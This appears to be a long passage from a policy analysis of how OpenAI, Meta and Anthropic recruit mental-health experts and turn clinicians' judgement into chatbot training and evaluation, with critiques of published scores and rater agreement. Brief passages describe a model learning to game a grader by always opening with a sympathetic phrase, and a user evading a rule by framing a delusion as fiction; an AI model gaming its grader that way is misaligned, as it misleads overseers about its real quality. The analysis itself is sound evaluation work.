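Suppose 40 specialists are qualified to join a council, and half of them think a company should alert parents only after several worrying messages. A company that wants to send fewer alerts could fill all eight seats from those 20 without offering anyone money or putting pressure on them. Every member would give an honest opinion, the council would unanimously support the company's plan, and nobody could detect the selection by checking whether the company had followed rules about fees.

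Professional bodies could nominate members instead, as the FDA now invites the public to do for its committees. This would make it harder for the company to choose only allies, but the nominating bodies have interests too, and may prefer senior office-holders to people who see patients every week, or want to protect their profession from competition by chatbots. The American Psychological Association would be an obvious choice to nominate psychologists to OpenAI's council, but it is already OpenAI's partner.

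A reasonable compromise is for the company to publish a list of the expertise it needs, for outside bodies to propose two or three candidates for each seat, and for the company to choose among them. It can reject a candidate who works for a competitor or is testifying against the company in court, but it can't keep searching until it finds one it likes.

A company can describe how it chose its members in a paragraph, whatever method it used. *Machine Learning Applications in Population and Public Health*, a set of guidelines for health researchers, explains that its organisers found their 17 panel members by consulting leading researchers and searching databases and professional networks. The members reported no direct conflicts of interest and agreed to disclose less direct ones. Readers still have to trust these self-reports, but they at least know what the organisers asked the members.

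Terms of office also affect independence. If a company can drop a member at any time, or decides each year whether to renew her appointment, she has a reason not to disagree with it repeatedly. A single fixed term of about three years removes most of that pressure, provided the company can dismiss a member early only for reasons written down in advance, such as leaking users' conversations. If a third of the seats change each year, the council keeps members who remember what the company promised the year before. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has announced how long its members serve.

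### Which people a council needs

Clinicians and technology researchers notice different problems. During very long sessions, for example, ChatGPT suggests that the user take a break. A therapist might worry that the suggestion will appear just as someone starts to describe a plan to die, and that the person will feel dismissed. A researcher who studies how people use software might design an experiment to test whether anyone follows the suggestion. OpenAI's council leans towards researchers, which makes it more important that its members hear from the clinicians in the Global Physician Network.

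People who have lived through a suicidal crisis can explain why a safeguard that seems sensible may fail. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some of them avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will. Sending the police can also be dangerous for people from minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. An engineer who thinks a helpline number is the safest answer may not know about these problems.

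People with lived experience can also write guidance themselves. A lived-experience advisory board at UMass Chan Medical School did so in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Support* (Harris, Goodman and colleagues, 2026). One of its suggestions is to show mental health resources in a banner or at the foot of the page, so that users can find help without first mentioning suicide. A grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health supported the work, so such a board can get money from sources other than AI companies.

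*Rethinking expertise in artificial intelligence ethics for global health* proposes permanent ethics councils in hospitals and health ministries, with seats reserved for the people most affected. The councils could decide which risks are unacceptable and when to pause an AI tool. The article also warns against filling such councils mainly with university-educated people. OpenAI's council fits that description fairly well.

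A company that reserves only one seat for lived experience asks that member to speak for people whose experiences may be very different. Someone rescued by emergency services may want the chatbot to call for help sooner, while someone restrained by them may want it to call later. With two or more such members, the council can see these disagreements. These members should receive the same fee as the professors and be free to leave a distressing discussion without explaining why. Some people have both professional and lived experience. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist Frances interviewed about how ChatGPT should treat suicidal users, has worked in suicide prevention for decades and has had suicidal thoughts herself.

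Teenagers know things about their own behaviour that adults on a council can only guess at, such as whether they would accept a parent's invitation to link accounts. The Jed Foundation wants young people to take part in design and risk assessment. But reading transcripts about self-harm could harm a 15-year-old, and a company would need a parent's consent to involve one. It may be safer to run a separate youth group with trained staff and let a young adult present its views to the council.

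Members from several countries would also improve the advice. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a World Health Organization estimate that 73 per cent of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries, although their primer concentrates on English-language material and the United States. In some countries attempting suicide is still a crime, so an alert to the authorities could expose a user to prosecution. The Global Physician Network, which has experience in 60 countries, could warn OpenAI about this, but only if someone asks its members about the alert as well as the chatbot's wording.

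The table below shows how a company might cover these kinds of knowledge with a council of ten. At least three members should work outside the company's home country.

**A possible council of ten**

| Seats | Who could propose candidates | A problem they might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Two suicide-prevention specialists | A suicide-prevention association | A rule that treats all self-injury as a suicide attempt |
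| Two clinicians who treat children and teenagers | Professional bodies in psychology and psychiatry | Wording that a 13-year-old would misread |
| Two researchers on technology and behaviour | Anyone, through an open call | A warning that users learn to click past |
| Two people who have lived through a suicidal crisis | Lived-experience organisations | A referral that people in crisis avoid |
| One specialist in privacy and children's rights | A civil liberties or children's rights group | An alert that reveals more than a parent needs to know |
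| One young adult | A separate youth group | A control that teenagers can easily get around |

### Fees, contracts and other ties

The companies disclose almost nothing about the terms on which their advisers work, so outsiders can't assess an important part of the advisers' independence. In their announcements, neither OpenAI nor Meta said whether the members receive a fee, what they may say in public or whether the company funds their research. These omissions don't show that the fees are high or the contracts restrictive, and the members may even be unpaid.

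A fee is often the least important thing a company gives a council member. A hypothetical professor who charges $400 an hour and works 40 hours a year for a company earns $16,000. If the company also gives her laboratory $500,000, the jobs of several junior colleagues may depend on its goodwill. Access to data can matter even more to people who study technology and mental health, because users' anonymised conversations let them write papers that researchers without access can't. A useful disclosure would therefore cover research grants, company shares and access to data as well as fees.

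Refusing to pay members would not solve this. Unpaid work suits professors with a university salary but excludes many people with lived experience, and clinicians who lose income when they cancel appointments. Paying every member the same published flat fee, whatever they recommend, is fairer and easier to defend.

Three members of OpenAI's council have ties that are already public:

- Dennis-Tiwary co-founded Arcade Therapeutics and is its chief scientific officer. OpenAI states this in her biography. Her company's digital games for mental health could gain or lose users depending on what ChatGPT offers anxious people.
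- Ross had advised OpenAI before. Earlier in 2025, the company appointed him to a group that advised it on philanthropy, which Associated Press' *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers* describes.
- Cerioli spoke at an OpenAI Forum event on teenagers and AI on 5 October 2026, according to Langreo (2026) in Education Week. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, moderated the panel and talked about ChatGPT for Teens. The other speakers included the head of the American Psychological Association and Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group.

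None of this is evidence that any member softened their advice. Experts in a small field often start companies, advise foundations and speak at events, and a council that excluded those who do might know less. Whether a member has a conflict of interest depends on the question under discussion. Dennis-Tiwary's company is irrelevant to the wording of an alert to parents, but she should probably sit out a discussion about whether ChatGPT should offer its own games for anxiety.

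The Associated Press story ends with a brief notice that the news agency has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI. AI companies could publish a similar line for each adviser and update it once a year. The FDA already requires such disclosures from its committee members. The Jed Foundation points out that drug companies must report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals, and it wants independent audits of AI companies to include funding disclosures and conflict checks.

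The same questions apply to the organisations that companies cite in their announcements. Meta worked with the Cyberbullying Research Center on questions that parents can ask their teenagers about AI, and Meta's council has a member from the National Council for Suicide Prevention. Meta didn't say in the announcement whether it gives either organisation money. When Meta later quoted Larry Magid of ConnectSafely in support of its alerts to parents, readers had the same reason to ask who funds his group. The share of an organisation's budget that comes from a company matters more than the amount, because $100,000 could be a fifth of a small charity's budget but a tiny fraction of a large university's.

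A company's membership in an outside organization can also create a tie. Anthropic has joined the Family Online Safety Institute, which campaigns for safer online experiences for children. If the institute later praised Claude's safeguards, readers would need to know that Anthropic was a member.

Confidentiality agreements are harder to judge because some secrecy is necessary. Advisers may see unreleased features or conversations in which users describe wanting to die, and a company can't let them repeat what they see. A fair agreement would protect this material but leave members free to express general opinions, publish their own research and tell the public that they resigned and broadly why. A clause that forbids criticism of the company would remove most of the value of having a well-known expert on the council, because the public couldn't tell whether her silence meant she approved.

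### What industry funding does to research

The most extensive evidence on how funding affects conclusions comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review published by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The industry-funded studies reported favourable results on effectiveness about 27 per cent more often and reached favourable conclusions about 34 per cent more often. With a 34 per cent increase, if 60 out of 100 studies with other funding favoured a product, about 80 out of 100 industry-funded studies would favour it.

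Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. A company can influence a result without falsifying anything, for example by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or by publishing only its successful trials. In industry-funded studies, the conclusions also agreed less often with the results, which suggests that funding affects how researchers interpret their data as well as how they collect it.

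The review's percentages can't be applied to expert councils, so they don't show that paid members are 34 per cent more likely to approve a feature. The review compared published studies, not the opinions of paid advisers, and some of the difference it found may arise because companies prefer to fund trials of drugs that already look promising. When a council gives advice on privacy, there is no measured result to compare with its conclusion.

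The ways sponsors influence research carry over better. A sponsor who designs a trial decides what to compare, and an AI company decides what to ask its council and which data to show it. If Meta asked its council members whether alerting a parent was better than not alerting one, they would probably say yes. They might answer differently if asked to compare the alert with a call from a trained counsellor. A company could influence an unpaid council in this way just as easily, so publishing the fees is only a partial remedy. Members also need the right to add their own questions and to ask for data.

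### Letting another organisation choose the experts

A company can avoid some of these problems by letting an outside organisation convene the experts. Anthropic does this through the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP), whose group advises on suicide, the subject on which OpenAI's council has a gap.

If IASP chooses the participants, Anthropic can't pick people who agree with it, and an expert who annoys the company doesn't automatically lose her place. The association can also reach specialists in many countries. But it covers a narrower subject than OpenAI's council, so Anthropic would have to look elsewhere for advice on questions such as whether adults become too attached to Claude.

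Anthropic still decides what to do with the guidance. In its announcement, it doesn't name the experts, say whether it pays IASP, or promise that IASP may publish advice that Anthropic rejects. A company may be able to pressure an association just as it could pressure an individual member. An association that gets a large share of its income from a company might hesitate to send it an angry report, or might leave out the participants most likely to write one.

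Several companies can also consult experts together through a shared convener. On 5 and 6 March 2026, Partnership on AI held a workshop on suicide and self-harm at OpenAI's office in New York. More than 50 people attended, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, people with lived experience, and representatives of the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, a crisis support service. Participants could use what they heard but needed consent to attribute it to a person or organisation. That rule makes it easier for employees to admit that a safeguard failed, but it also prevents the public from learning which company's safeguard it was.

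One argument for companies sharing an advisory group is that there are few specialists. Leibowicz and Saltz (2026), in *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health*, point out that many organisations rely on the same small pool of clinicians and affected users. If four companies each ask the same psychiatrist how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager, she does the work four times and each company learns only from its own mistakes. A shared group also depends less on any single company, though it can still depend on the industry as a whole, especially if its members hope to be invited back.

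Saltz and Leibowicz excluded external oversight of the companies from both the workshop and their primer, and the work did not initially focus on enforcement or liability. They wrote most of the primer to prepare for the meeting and edited it only lightly afterwards, so it is not a record of what the participants agreed. Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* (2026) announced plans for a standing advisory group and for three to five recommended practices that the participants agree on. Practices that every company can accept may be ones that most already follow, such as showing a helpline number.

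Partnership on AI calls itself a "trusted, independent convener" and says it is not a trade group. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies helped found it in 2016. Its 145 partner organisations in 19 countries include companies, universities and charities. In its account of the workshop, it doesn't say who paid for the event or how much of its own budget comes from companies that make chatbots.

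Its authors have criticised chatbot makers despite its closeness to the industry. The primer says that chatbots lack the clinical validation and oversight their role demands, and Leibowicz and Saltz write that companies' internal checks can't replace independent ones. But criticising the whole industry is less risky than publishing a finding against the company that provided the meeting room. Before they rely on a convener, companies and readers should therefore ask for its list of funders, the share of its income that comes from AI companies, and a written guarantee that it can publish its conclusions without those companies' approval.

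## Turning clinical judgement into model behaviour

Experts' judgement helps users only if it changes what the chatbot writes. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI described how it had used the work of clinicians from its Global Physician Network in an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had gone live on 3 October, eleven days before the company announced its expert council.

One of OpenAI's published sample conversations involves a difficult clinical judgement. A frightened user writes that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. A psychiatrist might recommend that the chatbot take the fear seriously without agreeing that aircraft are the cause. In the sample reply, ChatGPT acknowledges the user's fear and says that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. It suggests ways to calm down, such as breathing slowly and naming nearby objects,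 and asks whether the user feels able to talk to a friend or a professional. OpenAI doesn't say whether a clinician proposed this approach, but the example can be used to trace such a judgement through the company's process.

### Who decides at each of the five steps

OpenAI begins by listing the kinds of harm that could occur. For this update it chose three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. It started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and it thought its existing work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. OpenAI says the clinicians it consulted "validated" these areas, which suggests that it proposed the list and they agreed to it. The list covers the frightened user, but it does not obviously cover someone asking how to hide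 an eating disorder.

OpenAI then measures how often the problem arises, using tests, user research and data from real conversations. The company controls this step because it holds the conversations. It estimated that 0.07 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, with some overlap between the two groups. These estimates depend on how sensitive OpenAI makes its detection system, and the company warns that they may change substantially.

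In the third step, OpenAI reviews its definitions and policies with outside mental health and safety experts. A psychiatrist could object, for example, that a draft policy would have the chatbot argue with a delusional user, which might make the user more agitated. OpenAI doesn't say whether the experts had to approve the policies, or give an example of a policy it changed because of their feedback. It has already chosen the problem and begun to measure it by this step, so an expert who thinks it chose the wrong problem would be raising that objection late.

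To reduce the risk, OpenAI next changes both the model and the product around it. It changes the model through post-training, the stage in which a company takes a model that can already write fluently and teaches it how to behave with users. In this case, the product changes were to expand access to crisis hotlines, add reminders to take a break, and begin rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Clinicians can supply material for the training, but the company decides how much weight to give it relative to other aims, such as making the chatbot useful.

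Finally, OpenAI checks whether the changes worked and repeats the process where they did not. Clinicians rated responses at this stage, and software graded many more. The company also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. When it released the next version, GPT-5.1, it confirmed that it now ran these tests as part of its safety review before deployment. The clinicians' work can affect later releases through this review, but OpenAI decides which results are good enough.

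OpenAI asked the clinicians for their views but made the decisions itself at all five steps. The clinicians had more influence on the content of the model's answers than on which problems to study or when to release the model.

### From a clinician's answer to a trained model

More than 170 of the network's members took part over several months. They were psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, and each did at least one of four tasks:

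- write ideal responses to prompts about mental health
- analyse the model's responses from a clinical point of view
- rate the safety of responses from different models
- give general guidance and feedback on OpenAI's approach

The total therefore doesn't show how many clinicians did any one task. Someone who gave general feedback once and someone who wrote dozens of responses would both count towards the 170.

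OpenAI applies this work to the model through what it calls taxonomies, each a detailed guide to one type of sensitive conversation. A taxonomy describes the signs of such a conversation and the responses that OpenAI does and doesn't want. For the frightened user, it might list talk of outside forces controlling one's thoughts as a sign of a possible delusion. It might require the model to respond warmly, avoid confirming the belief and encourage contact with other people. OpenAI uses its taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance before and after release.

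Two common ways to use clinicians' work in training are to have the model imitate ideal responses they write and to train it to favour the answers they rate highest. OpenAI doesn't say how much it used either method, or whether it trained the model directly on the clinicians' own words. It may have used some of their responses mainly to write a better taxonomy or to design tests.

A taxonomy lets a few clinicians affect a very large number of conversations, because software can apply it to far more responses than they could read. But each translation can lose part of the original judgement. The psychiatrist's advice to take the fear seriously might become a rule that responses must express empathy. A grading program might then accept any response that opens with a sympathetic phrase, and the model could learn to use the phrase every time, even if a person in distress would find it cold.

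A company can check whether this has happened by having clinicians and the software grade the same responses, then comparing the grades. OpenAI's account reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time, but it doesn't report how often the software agreed with them. That missing figure would be among the most useful for an outside expert to request, because OpenAI relies on software for most of its later tests.

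The way OpenAI converts clinical judgements into a score can change which model ranks higher on its general health tests. HealthBench, which OpenAI developed with physicians, gives a response points for meeting a list of criteria. Longer responses have more chances to meet them, so OpenAI now adjusts scores for length. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), one of the safety reports it publishes with new models, GPT-5.1 scores 64.2 before this adjustment and GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the newer models, scores 55.6. After the adjustment, GPT-5.1 falls to 50.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol rises to 57.0.

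The adjustment is reasonable, because GPT-5.1's answers averaged more than 4,000 characters and few worried patients want to read that much. But it reverses the two models' ranking even though no physician changed a verdict. Experts who help write a test should therefore also see how the company calculates a total score from their criteria.

### Changes to the Model Spec

OpenAI also changed its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The company lists four goals that it made more explicit:

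- The model should support and respect the user's relationships with other people.
- It should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be connected to mental or emotional distress.
- It should respond safely and with empathy to possible signs of delusion or mania.
- It should pay closer attention to indirect signs that someone may be at risk of self-harm or suicide.

The second and third goals both apply to the frightened user. Under the fourth, the model should notice, for example, that someone who has said they feel like a burden is now asking how to give away a pet.

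OpenAI describes these four as "longstanding goals" and doesn't attribute any of them to the clinicians, so the clinicians may have confirmed or sharpened ideas the company already had. The new edition of the document is dated 27 October, more than three weeks after the model update went live, so the changes can't have appeared first in the public wording. OpenAI may still have used similar wording internally while it trained the model.

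The strength of a clinical rule in the Model Spec depends on the level OpenAI assigns it. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), nobody can override a "root" rule during a conversation, while context alone can override a "guideline". For instance, a request to talk like a pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. If the rule against confirming delusions were only a guideline, a user might get round it by presenting a delusion about mind-reading aircraft as part of a story. If it were a root rule, the model might refuse to help a novelist write about such aircraft. Clinicians can explain the harm each error would cause, but OpenAI chooses the level.

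A "system" level between these two lets OpenAI vary its rules by the user's age, so it can apply stricter limits to teenagers without changing the model's behaviour for adults.

The Model Spec is a statement of intent. OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it and that the public version may omit some details found in more specific policies. Readers could judge the clinicians' influence better from the taxonomies, which set out what the model should do in particular cases. OpenAI has described the taxonomies but did not publish them with its October account.

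### What the October 2025 results show

OpenAI assessed the update in three ways. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. Software graded responses to more than 1,000 conversations in each area. The company also estimated how often the model fell short in real use.

**OpenAI's results for its October 2025 update**

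| Area | Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o | Software grading: compliant responses, earlier GPT-5 to updated GPT-5 | Estimated fall in non-compliant responses in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe mental health symptoms | 39% (n = 677) | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (n = 630) | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (n = 507) | 50% to 97% | About 80% |

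All nine results show an improvement, so the model probably did improve by OpenAI's standards. The size of the improvement is much less certain.

The clinicians compared the October update with GPT-4o, so their percentages include any progress or decline that occurred before the update. OpenAI also used software to compare the update with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, which isolates the update's effect better but doesn't draw on the clinicians' judgement. OpenAI published no result in which clinicians compared the August and October versions, although that comparison would best show what the update achieved.

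OpenAI also reports the percentage fall without giving the rate before or after it, so readers cannot tell how many disliked responses remain. If clinicians had disliked 80 of every 100 GPT-4o responses about psychosis, a 39 per cent fall would leave about 49, but if they had disliked ten, it would leave about six.

The samples are fairly small for measuring the size of a change precisely. Suppose the 507 responses about emotional reliance included about 250 from each model, and that clinicians disliked 100 of GPT-4o's and 58 of the new model's. That would be a 42 per cent fall but, allowing only for chance, the true fall could be anywhere between about 24 and 56 per cent. OpenAI doesn't publish a margin of error. It also doesn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each response, or whether some of them had earlier written ideal responses for the same project. Either could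 have made them more favourable to the new model.

The choice of test conversations probably exaggerates the gains in the automated scores. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases in which its existing models did not yet respond ideally. If two equally good models each failed in ten conversations out of 100, but in different ones, the first would score zero and the second 100 per cent on a test made up only of the first model's failures. OpenAI's tests were not necessarily this one-sided, but the way it selected cases may explain some of the rise from 27 to 92 per cent.

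Testing a model on hard cases makes sense because dangerous responses are rare in ordinary use, so a random sample might contain too few to study. A test that every model passes also can't guide further work. But OpenAI says the error rates don't represent normal use, so the 27 per cent score doesn't mean that the August model gave bad answers to 73 per cent of users with severe symptoms.

The estimates from real use avoid part of this problem because they don't come from conversations chosen for their difficulty. But the company first has to find the relevant conversations, and may miss people who describe their distress indirectly. For self-harm, it also introduced other safeguards at about the same time, so the better model may not account for the whole 65 per cent.

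The automated tests and the estimates from real use count a response as "compliant" if it follows OpenAI's own taxonomy. Because the model was also trained on that taxonomy, a high score can show that it learned what the company wanted to teach, but not that this was the right thing to teach. If the taxonomy required recommending a helpline too early, a model that always did so would get a perfect score. Clinicians' ratings are a partial check, because a psychiatrist can dislike a response that follows the taxonomy. But none of these tests measured whether users felt better, sought help or stayed safe.

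OpenAI's two accounts also give different scores for self-harm. The October post gives a rise from 77 to 91 per cent. In the addendum, published the same day, compliance rose from 87.4 to 93.3 per cent in a test of conversations about a user's intention to self-harm, and from 80.5 to 89.0 per cent in a test of requests for instructions. The post may describe a different set of conversations, but OpenAI doesn't explain how the scores are related.

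OpenAI made a separate set of long test conversations because its safeguards had previously become less reliable as a conversation went on. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in these conversations. This matters for people like the frightened user in the published example, whose message comes after many earlier ones.

### Whether later models kept the improvement

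OpenAI has since made its tests more demanding. In the newer ones, software plays a user in distress and replies to the model over many messages. Another program then checks each of the model's messages against OpenAI's policies. The company published results for several models in July 2026.

**Share of messages that complied with OpenAI's policies in simulated conversations**

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
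|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

The scores did not rise steadily. On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than all four earlier models. About 14 per cent of its messages broke the policies, compared with about 2 per cent for GPT-5.4. Two smaller models released at the same time, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, did better than Sol, at 5.3 and 9.5 per cent. OpenAI does not explain Sol's result alongside the figures.

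These conversations are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI tests the models without some of the safeguards used in ChatGPT. To forecast behaviour in ordinary use, the company also took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used software to look for violations. It predicted about 40 per cent fewer unacceptable responses on mental health, a fall from roughly 30 to 20 in every 100,000 replies. It reported no significant change for self-harm. These results are reassuring about typical conversations, but a forecast based on ordinary traffic could miss a serious problem in the rare conversations that most concern a suicide specialist.

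GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The improvement on self-harm is less impressive because GPT-5.6 Sol had fallen well below GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Sol and Luna, two cheaper models released later that month, performed about as well as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. If the tests were unchanged, GPT-6 Sol may have kept its predecessor's weakness on self-harm.

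The company also tested Astra on conversations where no single message reveals that someone may want to hurt themselves or others, and reports significant gains. The aim of this test resembles a goal the company added to the Model Spec in October 2025, to pay closer attention to indirect signs. This is one of the few cases where outsiders can follow a principle from the Model Spec to a later test, though they can't tell whether a clinician suggested either.

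The uneven scores mean that clinicians' work on one model doesn't automatically carry over to the next. A company that credits its experts with an improvement in October should show them the next model's results before release, especially if a score has dropped. The experts might notice that most of the failures came from one kind of conversation that the previous model had handled well.

### Rules and tests for teenagers

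OpenAI has said more about how it turns its principles for teenagers into training. ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026, follows the Model Spec's principles for users under 18. OpenAI says these draw on developmental science and "guidance from experts", but doesn't name the experts in that passage. The company then adds stricter limits for teenagers to its safety policies on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance.

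OpenAI post-trained GPT-6 Astra to follow new rules when the company knows or predicts that the user is under 18. For example, the model should refuse romantic roleplay and not present itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need support, it should encourage them to talk to a parent, teacher, counsellor or another trusted person. Separate software and parental controls add further protection.

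Common Sense Media noted after the August launch that OpenAI had promised new under-18 evaluations. The Astra system card, published on 3 September, includes six of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six: self-harm, emotional reliance, sexual content, gore, eating disorders, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. The gains were largest on the last two. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol also improved on its predecessor on all six. GPT-6 Luna improved on five and scored slightly lower on self-harm, though OpenAI says the difference was not statistically significant.

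The tests use some of the hardest examples from real use. They measure how well a model follows OpenAI's standards for teenagers, not how teenagers fare after a conversation. OpenAI ran them with its protections for under-18s switched on, so the results don't apply to a 15-year-old whom the company mistakes for an adult. They also don't show how well the safeguards work in practice, which is what Common Sense Media asked.

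### Meta's review by teen mental health specialists

Meta's panel has more than 75 clinicians, all specialists in teenagers' mental health, so it is better suited to reviewing answers about suicide and self-harm than a general panel of physicians. The clinicians judged whether the answers were appropriate for teenagers, what worked well and what needed to change.

The one change that Meta describes is that its assistant should acknowledge a teenager's feelings when directing them to support, which goes a little beyond not ending the conversation too abruptly. If a 14-year-old writes that she cut herself last night, a reply that contains only a helpline number gives her correct information, but she may feel that she has said something wrong and not mention it again. A reply based on the clinicians' feedback would respond to what she said before giving the number.

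This change is sensible and specific, but Meta reports no scores from before or after it. The company also doesn't say how many clinicians recommended it, how it will train the assistant to do this, or which of the clinicians' suggestions it rejected. In Meta's announcement, Ji-yeon Lee, a psychologist at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies in South Korea, calls the review rigorous and says it also considered the wider conversation, suitable follow-up and different levels of risk. Meta chose to publish her comment but did not publish the review's findings.

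Readers can find the several weaknesses in OpenAI's results described above because the company published its sample sizes and named the models it compared. With Meta, readers can't tell whether the clinicians' feedback changed a few replies or most of them.

### What the panel can change and what the council can change

The Global Physician Network, led by the paediatrician Rebecca Soskin Hicks, reviews a chatbot's answers to health questions. OpenAI's *How Dr. Rebecca Soskin Hicks is helping patients navigate care between visits* (August 2026) described it as spanning 49 languages and 26 specialties. Its members had reviewed more than 700,000 responses, judging whether the chatbot gave correct medical information, recognised urgent problems, asked for missing information and expressed uncertainty. If 260 physicians had shared the work equally and spent two minutes on each response, each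 would have reviewed about 2,700 responses over 90 hours.

Much of this work may have little to do with people in crisis. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* cites the same total of 700,000 responses in connection with a tool for health workers, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of them concerned mental health. Before that launch, OpenAI's physician advisers tried the tool in 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated 99.6 per cent of its responses safe and accurate. A doctor checking a drug interaction is in a very different position from a teenager who wants to die, so this result is weak evidence of how safe ChatGPT is for the teenager.

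Even so, the panel has a documented way to influence what ChatGPT writes, through its members' responses, ratings and tests. Its members are not known to decide which products OpenAI builds. For example, a clinician can improve the chatbot's reply to a lonely 16-year-old without being asked whether a chatbot should offer him companionship.

Members of OpenAI's expert council can discuss whether a feature should exist, but the company's October account of how it trained the model doesn't mention the council. OpenAI also hasn't described any way that the council's advice shapes a taxonomy, a training example or a test. The members may have influenced these privately, for instance through the clinicians who advise on policy.

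A company could connect the two groups by showing its council each taxonomy, and the cases the clinicians disagreed on, before using the taxonomy for training. The council could also choose some topics for new tests. For the user who fears the aircraft, the clinicians might work on how the chatbot should answer, while the council considers whether the company should limit very long conversations with someone who seems to be losing touch with reality.

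## When the experts disagree with each other

A company that trains a chatbot on clinicians' verdicts needs to know how often other clinicians would agree with them. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI measured how often its experts agreed on whether a response was desirable or undesirable. They agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which OpenAI described as "fair" reliability. Some of that agreement could be due to chance, since two clinicians who never read the responses would also match fairly often.

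### Why 75 per cent agreement can mean very different things

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agreed no more often than chance would predict. Expected agreement depends on how often each rater approves of a response. Take two clinicians who agree on 75 per cent of responses:

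- If each calls half the responses desirable, they would both say "desirable" by chance 25 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both say "undesirable" another 25 per cent. Expected agreement is 0.50, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50.
- If each calls 80 per cent desirable, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22.

The clinicians in the second example agree mostly about which responses are good. Each clinician would object to 40 of the 200 responses, but both would object to only 15 of the 65 that drew any objection. In the first example, both would object to 75 of 125. A company looking for dangerous responses could rely on the first pair much more than the second.

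OpenAI's post doesn't report how often its clinicians approved of a response or how many of them rated each one, so readers can't calculate the real kappa. Nor can they infer it from the word "fair", because scales define the word differently. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale on which a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, while *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale for a related statistic on which fair means 0.40 to 0.59. Each of the two examples above would count as fair on one of these scales.

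HealthBench, OpenAI's general health test, offers a rough guide. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met a given criterion. The physicians said yes 77 per cent of the time and split on 22.5 per cent of cases. If exactly two physicians had rated each case, kappa would be about 0.36. If OpenAI's mental health experts approved of responses equally often, their kappa would be between about 0.18 and 0.35. Their kappa could be higher, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations and the experts may have approved of fewer responses.

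### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising together. They then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight scales, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm, without knowing which model had written it.

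They agreed poorly on all eight. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The researchers count anything below 0.40 as poor.

The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses that might support suicidal thoughts than about responses to people with ADHD, even though clinical guidance on suicide is stricter. They were about as divided on responses that might reinforce hallucinations as on those about suicide. So they agreed least on some of the subjects where companies most want expert help.

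In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different approach. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user and was fairly lenient if there was nothing. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. The third wanted responses to consider the user's culture and be explicit about the limits of AI.

Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent their profession. Each rated every response only once, so the study can't show how consistently a psychiatrist would score the same response. The researchers also say the third psychiatrist saw the most potential for harm, based on that person's high scores on the harm scales. But in the published scoring guide, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so those scores may mean the opposite.

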